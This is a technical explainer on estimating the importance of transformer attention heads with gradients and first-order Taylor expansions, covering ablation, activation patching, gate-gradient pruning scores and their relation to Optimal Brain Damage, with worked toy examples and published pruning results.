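# Gradient and first-order Taylor estimates of attention head importance

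## Attention heads, ablation and the linear estimate

First-order estimates of attention head importance use gradients to approximate how a transformer's output would change if one of its attention heads were removed. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and each contains many attention heads, small units that move information from one position in a text to another. Engineers want to know which heads matter so that they can delete the rest and get a smaller, faster model. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, want to know which heads are responsible for a particular behaviour. Both groups can switch a head off and see what changes, but that takes a separate run of the model for every head. First-order estimates avoid these runs by measuring how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in each head and assuming that the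 slope stays the same until the head is fully removed.

### What a head computes

A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token's position, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. Attention layers, each a set of heads that work in parallel, alternate with MLP layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, which are raw scores for every token that could come next, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

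Write xⱼ for the stream vector at position j. A head multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The match between the query at position i and the key at position j determines how much attention i pays to j:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax exponentiates all the scores for position i and divides each by their total, so the attention weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, carries the result back to the width of the stream:

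hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The vector hᵢ is the head's output at position i, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the averaged values of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a sum with one term per head, because the large matrix can be cut into one block per head. The sum makes it easier to define "removing a head" as dropping that head's term and leaving the rest of the layer unchanged.

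### Switching a head off

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wrote the switch into the equation. Number the heads of a layer and give each a gate ξ, which they called a mask variable:

layer output = ξ₁h₁ + ξ₂h₂ + … + ξₙhₙ

A gate value of 1 keeps the head and a value of 0 removes it. Michel and colleagues used only these two values in their ablations, but the formula also works for values in between, such as 0.9. Gradient methods depend on this because a derivative measures the effect of a very small change in the gate.

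Measuring importance also requires a metric, the number whose change one records. A common choice is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Another is the logit difference, the correct token's logit minus the logit of some wrong token.

Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative and measures the change in the metric. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over a dataset, or its output on another input, and the choice affects the result. The rest of the forward pass then runs as usual on the altered residual stream, so the measured change includes how later heads and MLP layers respond, and some of them may compensate for the loss.

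Activation patching is a more targeted version of ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations (the intermediate vectors, including head outputs). Then one runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces a single activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching heads that process only these shared features should have little effect. Zeroing such a head might well damage the model's output, even though the head doesn't help distinguish the two landmarks.

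With M for the metric, h for the head's output on the original prompt and h′ for its output on the contrast prompt, the measured effect is

M(run with h′ in place of h) − M(original run)

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of this quantity's average over many pairs of prompts.

Ablation and patching can also miss heads that matter. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, overwriting one with its value from a corrupted prompt changes little, because the other still produces the answer. Both heads then appear unimportant when tested one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in the other direction here, from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, where either head alone restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, the advice is reversed. So even a gradient estimate that agrees perfectly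 with ablation or patching matches only the effect of one particular intervention on one head, which may not be what someone means by importance.

### Counting the runs

Exact measurement needs one run per head, plus one with the model intact. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) called this exhaustive procedure the oracle and judged that it took too much computation for routine use. They worked on image networks and removed feature maps, whereas later authors removed heads.

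Masking heads one at a time is practical for small models. Michel and colleagues did this for the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of a translation model, rescoring the model on a test set each time. They did the same for the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Most of these tests showed that the head hardly mattered. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount, and removing four of those eight improved it.

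The number of runs grows quickly with the size of the model and the detail of the analysis. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is small by current standards, has 48 layers of 25 heads, 1,200 in total. Measuring each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs per prompt. Ablating individual neurons takes far more. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

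### The straight-line estimate

Take one head, string its outputs at all positions together into a single vector a, and let δ be the change that the intervention makes to it. For removal δ = −a; for activation patching δ is the contrast value minus the current one. Taylor's theorem splits the change in the metric into parts, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out for exactly this case:

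M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of a. The first-order estimate keeps only the first-order term, which is the product of this gradient and δ. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes this for one entry at a time. On a graph of the metric against the activation, the estimate is the slope at the current value multiplied by the change in the activation.

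H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The second-order term ½ δᵀHδ corrects only for the curvature at the starting point a. Φ(δ) is the remainder. Zhang and Wang bound it by L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ limits how fast the Hessian can change on the straight path from a to a + δ.

Halving δ halves the first-order term, but it reduces the second-order term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth, so the first-order term dominates when δ is small enough. Removing a head, however, is a change of fixed size, as large as the head's whole output, and Taylor's theorem does not guarantee that this is small enough. Molchanov and colleagues give the error of the first-order estimate for a single number a as half the second derivative times δ², with the derivative taken at some unknown point between the start and end of the change. The error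 can therefore be large even if the curve is almost flat where the slope is measured, because the curve may bend sharply further on.

The estimate is still attractive because it takes little computation. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train these networks, starts from the metric and works back towards the input. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to turn the derivative of the metric with respect to the layer's output into the derivative with respect to its input. It has to pass through every layer between the metric and the early layers, so it computes the derivative with respect to every head output. Training normally discards the activation derivatives once the weight derivatives have been computed, but here we keep them for the estimate.

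One backward pass is enough for all the heads because their derivatives describe the same unaltered run. Ablations cannot share a run, because removing each head changes all later activations in a different way. Computing derivatives forward from the inputs would require one pass per input variable, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), whereas the backward method needs only one pass when the metric is a single number. *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020) reports that the backward method takes at most about four times as long as evaluating the function itself. It also needs memory to store the forward run's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them.

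Estimating the effect of removing each head takes one forward and one backward pass, plus one dot product per head. Taking replacement values from a contrast prompt adds a second forward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so the version with a contrast prompt is equivalent to about four runs of the model. That is about 30,000 times faster than the 120,000 patching runs for GPT-2 XL. Nanda says this comparison is slightly unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole heads or layers first and split up only the ones that matter.

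Because each head's output is added to the residual stream, a small change to that output has the same effect as the same change to the stream just after that attention layer. All heads in a layer therefore share one gradient vector at each position, and their first-order estimates differ only because their δ's differ. The estimate for changing all the heads in a layer together is the sum of the estimates for changing each one, but the actual effects need not add up this way.

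### Two heads and one bend

A toy model small enough to work out by hand shows what the straight line can miss. Two heads in the last layer each add 2 to the margin z, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the only alternative. With gates on both heads,

z = 2ξ₁ + 2ξ₂,  loss = ln(1 + e^(−z))

With both gates at 1, the margin is 4, the model gives the correct answer a probability p of 0.982, and the loss is 0.0181. Closing the first gate while the second stays at 1 lowers the margin to 2 and the probability to 0.881, and raises the loss to 0.1269. The measured effect of removing head 1 is therefore a 0.1088 increase in loss.

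The first-order estimate uses the derivative of the loss with respect to ξ₁ at the starting point, which is −2(1 − p), or −0.0360. Moving the gate from 1 to 0 changes ξ₁ by −1, so the estimated increase in loss is 0.0360, about a third of the actual increase.

| Metric | Measured change when head 1 goes | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Margin z | −2 | −2 |
| Loss | +0.1088 | +0.0360 |

The estimate is exact for the margin because z is linear in ξ₁. Both rows use the same heads and the same intervention, so the whole error comes from converting the margin into a loss. At a margin of 4 the model is already nearly certain, and a slightly smaller margin barely raises the loss. The loss gets steeper as the gate closes, and at gate 0 the slope is −0.2384, more than six times what it was at the start. The second-order term adds 0.0353, which brings the estimate to 0.0713. The remainder is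 0.0375, larger than either of the first two terms, so a full removal is evidently not a small change for this loss.

Heimersheim and Nanda reach a similar view of metrics from practical experience. They trust the logit difference most, partly because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, and warn that the log-probability of the correct answer flattens out once that answer is the model's top guess. Probabilities are even less linear. In their example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

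Using the margin as the metric removes the nonlinearity at the end of the network, which is the only one in the toy model. In a real transformer, an early head's output still passes through the softmaxes of later heads, MLP layers, and the normalisation steps that rescale the residual stream. Any of these can make the response nonlinear, whatever the metric.

How much the curvature matters depends on what the scores are used for. By symmetry, both toy heads get the same estimate, 0.0360, and have the same measured effect when removed alone. The estimates therefore rank the heads correctly, as a tie, even though they are wrong by a factor of three. If the estimate had fallen short by a third for one head and by nine tenths for the other, the ranking would have been wrong too. So the linear estimate can be good enough for ranking heads but useless for sizing their effects, provided that its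 errors are roughly similar across heads, which Taylor's theorem does not guarantee.

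## The gradient of a gate placed on each head

In 2019, Michel and colleagues scored heads for pruning by the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's gate. The idea is about thirty years older than their paper, and researchers still use the score on current models.

### Skeletonization

In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, attached a coefficient α to every unit of a small neural network and multiplied the unit's activity by it. They wanted to know how much the network's error E would rise without the unit. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training set for each unit, so they put a derivative in place of the difference:

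E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α, taken at α = 1

The minus sign appears because removing a head lowers α by 1. The coefficients always stay at 1 and are only a formal device for getting the right derivative from backpropagation.

The full procedure trained the network to an acceptable error, removed the unit with the smallest estimated relevance, retrained and repeated. In one toy task, seven features described each train, and two well-chosen features were enough to separate the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. The procedure left a sufficient pair of features in all 100 repetitions, while random removal would have done so 9.5% of the time.

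Mozer and Smolensky also encountered the flat loss that causes the problem in the two-head example. One of their networks had a hidden unit for a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases and another for the single exception. They trained it on squared error, which flattens out as an output approaches its target. The network learned the exception last, and by then the error on the other 15 cases was almost flat, so the rule unit scored slightly lower in relevance than the exception unit (0.029 against 0.033). With absolute error, whose slope with respect to the output stays the same size, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. They therefore trained on squared error and measured relevance with absolute error, whereas Michel and colleagues differentiated the loss itself.

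### From the gate to the head's output

The score of Michel and colleagues is the average size of the gate gradient over examples x:

I_h = E | ∂L(x)/∂ξ_h |

To see what this measures, write Att_h(x) for the head's outputs at all positions, strung together into one vector, and let ã = ξ_h Att_h(x) be the gated version that the layer adds to the residual stream. The gate can affect the loss only through ã. The chain rule therefore gives one term for each entry k of the vector:

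∂L/∂ξ_h = Σₖ (∂L/∂ãₖ)(∂ãₖ/∂ξ_h) = Σₖ Att_h(x)ₖ · ∂L/∂ãₖ

The second equality holds because ãₖ grows at the rate Att_h(x)ₖ as the gate opens. With the gate at 1, ã is the head's ordinary output and the sum is a dot product, so

I_h = E | Att_h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x) |

Zero ablation changes the head's output by δ = −Att_h(x), so the first-order estimate of its effect on the loss is the negative of the dot product. In the two-head example, a head contributes 2 to the margin and the loss slope is −0.0180 per unit of margin, so the gate slope is 2 × (−0.0180) = −0.0360.

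Programmers can insert gates fixed at 1 and read off their gradients. They can also get the same values without changing the model, by saving each head's output and the gradient at that output, then taking their dot product. The result is the same whether they save the output before or after the output projection. If u is the head's averaged value vector, h = W_O u its output and g the gradient at h, then the gradient at u is W_Oᵀg, and u · W_Oᵀg equals h · g.

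Michel and colleagues take the absolute value so that examples with opposite signs do not cancel, but the score then no longer distinguishes a useful head from a harmful one. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) therefore keeps both the signed and absolute versions. Amplifying a head would lower the loss if its gate gradient is negative and raise the loss if it is positive.

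### The procedure

1. Choose the examples. Michel and colleagues used the training data or part of it. For their translation model they used news test sets from 2009 to 2012 and tested the pruned model on the 2013 set.
2. Run the model forward and backward with every gate at 1, and record the gate gradients.
3. Take the absolute value for each example and average over examples.
4. Divide each average by the ℓ2 norm of its layer, the square root of the sum of the squared averages of all heads in that layer.
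5. Sort all the heads in the model, remove the lowest 10%, measure performance, remove the next 10%, and continue without retraining.

The formula of Michel and colleagues takes the absolute value of each example's gate gradient before averaging. This is easy to get wrong because deep-learning software normally sums gradients over a batch, so if the whole batch shares one gate, gradients of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. The pseudocode in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the score to image generators, takes the absolute value once per batch, as do JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*. For two examples with gate gradients of 0.3 and −0.2, the original formula gives 0.25, while the batch version gives 0.05. The batch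 version's result also depends on which examples share a batch. Giving each example its own copy of the gate avoids the problem.

Sorting the heads only once is also a shortcut. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) argues that removing even one head changes the gradients, so the scores of the remaining heads are out of date.

### Dividing by the layer's norm

Normalisation leaves the order of heads within a layer alone but can change how heads in different layers compare. Take two layers, P and Q, with two heads each:

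| Head | Raw score | Norm of its layer | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.00 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| P2 | 0.10 | 1.005 | 0.100 |
| Q1 | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.707 |
| Q2 | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.707 |

Pruning by raw score removes both Q heads first. Pruning by normalised score removes P2 first, although its estimated effect on the loss is five times that of either Q head. P2's normalised score is low because another head in its layer has a much larger raw score, while Q1 and Q2 get high normalised scores because their raw scores are equal. A normalised score measures a head's importance relative to the other heads in its layer, so it no longer estimates the change in loss.

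Scaling the scores so that their squares sum to 1 in each layer makes some sense if the aim is to keep the network working. The highest-scoring head in a layer of twelve then always scores at least 1/√12, or 0.289, so a layer whose gradients are all small can't lose every head at the very start. Michel and colleagues adopted this step from Molchanov and colleagues and did not report pruning results without it.

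In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 using the same minimum and maximum for all heads, so differences between layers remain. When they pruned BERT by gate gradient on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, most of the removed heads came from the lower layers. They consider this uneven removal one reason pruned models break down.

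### How much Michel and colleagues removed

Michel and colleagues ran their main experiment on two trained models. The first, an English-to-French translation model, has three kinds of attention (within the source sentence, within the translation, and from the translation to the source), each with 6 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288 heads. The second, BERT-base, has 144 heads and was fine-tuned on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

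The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance noticeably suffered. That is roughly 58 heads in each model. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. On three other language tasks, fine-tuned BERT models tolerated the loss of 50% or 60% of their heads. Ordering the heads by gradient also worked better than ordering them by single-head ablations, and took less time to compute.

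How many heads the translation model could lose depended heavily on the kind of attention. It still produced reasonable translations with only 20% of the heads left in either kind of attention within a sentence, but removing more than 60% of the heads that connect the translation to the source sentence ruined its output. Removing half of BERT's heads made it only 17.5% faster on large batches and hardly any faster on small ones.

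The importance score can be used to find dispensable heads only once training has produced some. Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning at different stages of training on a smaller German-English model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the translation score.

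These curves show whether the lowest-ranked heads can be safely deleted as a group, but not whether a head with twice the score has twice the effect. Without a comparison with random removal, they also cannot show whether the ranking is good or the model is so redundant that almost any order would work.

### Gradient size alone

Some papers cite Michel and colleagues but don't multiply the gradient by the head's output. *Pruning for Performance* (Do, Saran and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines a head's importance as E|∂L/∂h|, the average size of the gradient at the head's output h. This measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change of fixed size in h. It does not estimate the effect of ablating the head, because that also depends on the output that ablation removes.

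Suppose that head 1 in the two-head example contributed 3.9 to the margin and head 2 only 0.1:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient at the output | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| Size of gate gradient | 0.0701 | 0.0018 |
| Measured rise in loss on removal | 0.6262 | 0.0019 |

The gradient at the output is the same for both heads, since an extra unit of margin has the same effect whichever head supplies it. The gate gradient ranks the heads correctly and is nearly exact for head 2, but it misses most of head 1's effect.

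The same tie occurs in real transformers. All heads in a layer share one gradient vector at the residual stream, so its size can't rank them. The gradient before the output projection does differ between heads, but only because their output matrices differ. Doubling a head's values and halving its output matrix leaves the model's output unchanged. This halves the gradient before the projection but doesn't change the gate gradient.

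Do and colleagues used their score to prune a multilingual BERT that classified idioms and metaphors in Konkani, an Indian language. For each task they removed the 12 heads, out of 144, that had a score of zero. Accuracy rose from 82% to 83% on idioms and fell from 88% to 78% on metaphors. The metaphor test set had only 40 sentences, so the fall amounts to about four sentences. Even with a larger test set, the experiment would be little help in choosing between scores, because a head whose gradient is exactly zero on every example also has a gate gradient of zero.

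### Larger and newer models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied which attention heads a language model needs for in-context learning, where it picks up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Their model, OPT-66B, has 66 billion parameters and 64 layers of 72 heads. They directly measured the effect of removing each of the 64 MLP layers, but judged this infeasible for the 4,608 heads and used the gate gradient in its product form instead.

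They removed heads in steps of 10%, lowest scores first, and tested the model on 14 tasks. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. On two tasks, accuracy with no examples in the prompt rose at that point. Removing 20% of the MLP layers as well lowered average accuracy by 5 percentage points in the same setting.

Head rankings correlated positively between every pair of tasks, though sometimes weakly. The lowest correlation that Bansal and colleagues discuss is 0.13, between ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, and two others. With 70% of heads removed, the model did better on ReCoRD when the heads were chosen by a ranking averaged over all tasks than by ReCoRD's own ranking. A task's own gate gradients evidently do not always give the best order for removing heads, at least when so many are removed at once.

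Choi and colleagues supply the comparison with random removal. They pruned BERT-base on eight language tasks, where the intact model averages 86.80:

| Heads removed | Random order | Lowest gate gradient first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.42 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 84.47 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 79.50 |

With 10% of heads removed, the ranking hardly matters, because BERT can lose almost any tenth of its heads with little effect. At 50%, the ranking adds nearly 10 points to the average score. Some abrupt drops don't show in the average, however. On CoLA, the model pruned by gate gradient scored 77.21 with 10% of heads removed, slightly above the intact model, then 73.17 at 30% and 59.48 at 50%. Choi and colleagues found that some of the low-scoring heads removed during such a drop had been attending closely to the words that decided the answer. When they combined the gate gradient with a measure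 of how concentrated each head's attention is, the 50% average rose to 81.43. They tuned the mixture separately for each task and pruning level, so part of that gain may come from the tuning.

Results outside language are similar but less uniform. JadAllah and colleagues trained a 48-head transformer on each of 40 tabular datasets, then removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads in different orders. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first worked best in 116 of the 160 comparisons, random order in 33, and highest-scoring first in 11. They also tried setting the gates to the normalised scores during training, which improved the result in only 35 of those 116 cases.

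Other researchers remove the highest-scoring heads to test whether the model uses them. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on five tasks together and deleted the 30% of heads with the highest scores for one task. Deleting the top heads for MultiNLI reduced accuracy on that task from 83.9% to 58.2%, while deleting as many heads at random reduced it to 80.7%. Deleting the top heads for a sentiment task reduced MultiNLI accuracy to 69.5%, so the top heads include some that the tasks share and some that they don't.

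Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for heads that are important for particular languages in three multilingual models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They changed the score to count only examples where the gate gradient is negative, which means that removing the head is predicted to raise the loss. They then switched off the top 2% of heads for each language, excluding heads that ranked highly for every language. In Aya-23-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this raised perplexity on Chinese text from 8.66 to 14.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads raised it only to 8.94.

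The ranking also depends on the training run. In *Picking the Underused Heads*, Liu and Chen (2023) fine-tuned the text-generation model BART-large to summarise dialogues, and got somewhat different head scores with different random seeds and learning rates. They averaged the scores over runs and selected the heads that scored consistently high or low in each layer. Masking the high-scoring heads lowered one standard measure of summary quality by 3.4%, compared with 0.5% for the low-scoring heads.

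## Taylor pruning criteria and why they take absolute values

Michel and colleagues describe their head score as equivalent to the criterion that Molchanov and colleagues proposed in 2016 for image networks. Both keep the first-order term of the Taylor expansion and ignore the rest. Optimal Brain Damage, the best-known earlier method, drops the first-order term and uses the second-order term instead, because the first-order term averages zero once a network has finished training. Gate gradients rank heads in trained models much better than chance despite this zero average, because they estimate a different quantity from Optimal Brain Damage.

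### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to delete individual weights from a network that read handwritten digits. They expanded the change in the error E for a change δw in the weights:

δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is an entry of the gradient and hᵢⱼ an entry of the Hessian. They then made three assumptions. Training has reached a local minimum, so every gᵢ is zero. Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, so the cross terms vanish. The error is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms vanish too. Deleting a weight means δwᵢ = −wᵢ, which leaves

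saliency of weight i = ½ hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

The full Hessian of the network's 2,578 weights would have had about 6.5 million entries, but computing its diagonal took roughly as much computation as a gradient. No diagonal entry is negative at a minimum, so the saliencies need no absolute value. The predicted rise in error agreed well with the measured rise for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that the neglected terms became too large. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) kept the whole Hessian and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

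### A zero average with a non-zero spread

Molchanov and colleagues accepted in 2016 that the first-order term averages out. Let y be the gradient at a unit's output multiplied by that output, on one example. After enough training the mean of y tends to zero, but y still varies from example to example, and its absolute value does not average to zero. If y follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

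E|y| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

(They call this proportional to the variance of y, but the formula gives the standard deviation.)

The two-head example shows the difference once its labels include some exceptions. With both gates at 1, the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.982. Suppose this answer is right on 98.2% of examples, the alternative is right on the other 1.8%, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases. The margin of 4 is then the best possible. The gate gradient of head 1 is −0.0360 on an ordinary example and +1.9640 on an exception, which average to exactly zero across all examples.

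| Quantity for head 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Average gate gradient | 0 |
| Average absolute gate gradient | 0.0707 |
| Second-order estimate of the average change in loss | 0.0353 |
| Measured average change in loss on removal | 0.0728 |
| Measured average size of the change per example | 0.1408 |

Optimal Brain Damage estimates the change in the average loss. The first-order term is useless for this here, and the second-order term gives about half the true value. The absolute gate gradient estimates the average size of the per-example changes, and also gives about half the true value. It is close to 0.0728, the measured change in the average loss, only by coincidence. If four heads contributed 1 each instead of two contributing 2, the score would be 0.0353, but the measured change in the average loss would be only 0.0125.

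Pruning aims to keep the average loss low, so the score is a good guide only if the heads that most change the loss on individual examples are also the ones whose removal raises the average loss. There is some theoretical reason to expect this, because the mean squared gate gradient can be used to estimate the curvature of the loss.

The Gaussian assumption affects the number more than the argument. In the example, σ is 0.2658, so the formula predicts an average absolute gradient of 0.2121. This is three times the true value because y takes two very unequal values.

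Squaring y can also rank heads differently from taking its absolute value, because squaring gives more weight to large values on a few examples. Suppose head A has a gate gradient of +1 on 1% of examples, −1 on another 1%, and zero on the rest, while head B has +0.05 on half the examples and −0.05 on the other half. The average absolute value is 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, so B ranks higher. The average square is 0.02 for A and 0.0025 for B, so A ranks higher.

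In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) used the square instead of the absolute value, but their standard version averages the gradient over a minibatch before squaring, so positive and negative values can still cancel. At a stationary point, the average over B independent examples has an expected square of σ²/B, where σ² is the variance across examples. Every head's score therefore shrinks by the same factor, and the ranking survives if the squares are averaged over many minibatches. Using the whole training set as one batch would give every head a score of zero. In tests on two image classifiers, the rank correlation with measured importance was 0.965 for minibatch gradients and 0.944 for per-example gradients on ResNet-101, and 0.932 and 0.944 on DenseNet-201.

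### Why not prune whatever lowers the loss?

Another argument for absolute values applies even when the change in loss is measured exactly. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues used exhaustive oracle measurements of this change to prune the 4,224 feature maps of an image network in two orders. Accuracy stayed higher when they started with the maps that had the smallest absolute change than when they started with those that had the most negative change, even though removing the latter lowers the loss. They argue that large changes of either sign make the network unstable as they accumulate.

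In the 2019 experiments on ResNet-18, squared Optimal Brain Damage scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with measured importance, but pruning by the signed scores, as the original method prescribes, worked poorly. Some diagonal second derivatives of a deep network are negative, and pruning by signed score removes the units with those derivatives first. Molchanov and colleagues attribute the poor results to the instability this causes.

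The 2016 results favour the first-order term of the expansion over the second-order term for ranking units, though not on every network. For an image network retrained to recognise bird species, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.73 for the Taylor score and 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, both scored 0.58. Across layers, the raw Taylor score reached only 0.14 on the bird network, but dividing the score by each layer's norm raised this to 0.73. Michel and colleagues copied this step.

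### Deriving the gate gradient from the weights

Optimal Brain Damage scores weights and Michel and colleagues score gates, but for one of a head's matrices the two kinds of first-order score are the same number. With u, h = W_O u and g as before, now indexed by position i, the gradient for the head's own slice W_O of the output projection is

∂L/∂W_O = Σᵢ gᵢ uᵢᵀ

Multiply each weight by its gradient and add up over the slice:

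Σ (weight × gradient) = Σᵢ gᵢᵀ W_O uᵢ = Σᵢ gᵢ · hᵢ = ∂L/∂ξ

The last step is the dot-product form of the gate gradient. It also follows more directly, because multiplying W_O by ξ has the same effect as multiplying the head's output by ξ.

The same reasoning works for the value matrix. Multiplying W_V by ξ multiplies every value vector by ξ and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the output again scales by ξ. If the values have a bias, the sum must also include the product of the bias and its gradient. When several heads share one value matrix, the sum over that matrix gives the total of those heads' gate gradients.

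It fails for queries and keys. Multiplying W_Q by ξ multiplies the attention scores by ξ, which makes the attention more or less concentrated. At ξ = 0 the head attends equally to every available position and still produces an output. The sum over W_Q therefore estimates the effect of making the head's attention uniform. The sum over W_K estimates the same effect, and the two sums are equal when there are no biases.

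The link to the weights also makes the stationary-point argument exact. Training adjusts weights, so it doesn't necessarily bring the gradient at an activation to zero. But if every weight's gradient averages zero over the training data, so does any sum of weights times their gradients, including the gate gradient.

### Deriving the effect of an ℓ2 penalty

Many networks train with an added penalty on large weights. Take the explicit form, in which training minimises L + (λ/2)‖w‖². At a stationary point the two gradients balance for every weight:

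∂L/∂w = −λw

Substituting this into the sum over the output slice gives

average gate gradient = Σ w × (−λw) = −λ‖W_O‖²

The signed average is no longer zero, but it depends only on the norm of the head's output slice, not on what the head does. Two heads with output slices of equal norm get the same value even if one is essential and the other useless. The first-order estimate is that removing either head raises the loss by λ‖W_O‖², so ranking heads by the signed average would rank them by the size of their output weights. The norm does not determine the spread of the gate gradient over examples.

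This result holds only at exact convergence, on the training distribution and with that form of penalty. Transformer training often uses decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step and reaches a different balance with the loss gradient when the optimiser rescales each weight's gradient. Training of large language models also usually stops well before any stationary point.

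### Summing before or after the absolute value

There are two ways to score a group of weights, such as a head's output slice: squaring the sum of the products of weight and gradient, or summing the squares of those products. Molchanov and colleagues described both in 2019. Only the first estimates the effect of removing the whole group, because if removing one weight raises the loss and removing another lowers it by the same amount, removing both leaves it unchanged to first order. The second adds up the squared effects of removing each weight alone, so it can be large even when removing the group would not change the loss.

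For attention heads, the second score has another defect. Rotating a head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in W_O doesn't change what the model computes, but it can change this weight-by-weight score. Suppose a row of W_O has weights (1, 1) and gradients (0.5, −0.5). The products are 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0, while their absolute values sum to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the weights are (1.41, 0) and the gradients are (0, −0.71), so both sums are 0.

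Measured results are mixed. On ResNet-101, gate scores had a rank correlation of 0.965 with measured importance, compared with 0.874 for weight-by-weight scores and 0.587 for the size of the weights alone. Molchanov and colleagues also found that the sum over a large group of weights could correlate very poorly, which they attribute to gradients averaging out at convergence. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map to a standard size, probably contributes. A gate placed before it has almost no gradient because the normalisation undoes any small rescaling, although it cannot undo the removal of a feature map. For the first convolution in each block of ResNet-18, moving the gate from after batch normalisation to before it reduced the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275. A gate on an attention head should likewise come after any normalisation of that head's own output.

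In *Gradient-based Intra-attention Pruning on Pre-trained Language Models*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022) sum the products of weights and gradients before taking the absolute value. Their method, GRAIN, scores each candidate unit by E|Σ weight × gradient|, which gives the head score of Michel and colleagues when applied to a head's slice of the output weights. They preferred to remove smaller units, either single dimensions of a head's queries and keys or single dimensions of its values. Cutting BERT to 5% of its transformer weights this way gave 83.6 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, compared with at most 81.4 when they removed whole heads. Replacing the gradient scores with random ones lowered the result of a closely related version from 83.4 to 65.7. They also trained the models to imitate an unpruned one during pruning, so these results reflect both the importance scores and a lot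 of retraining.

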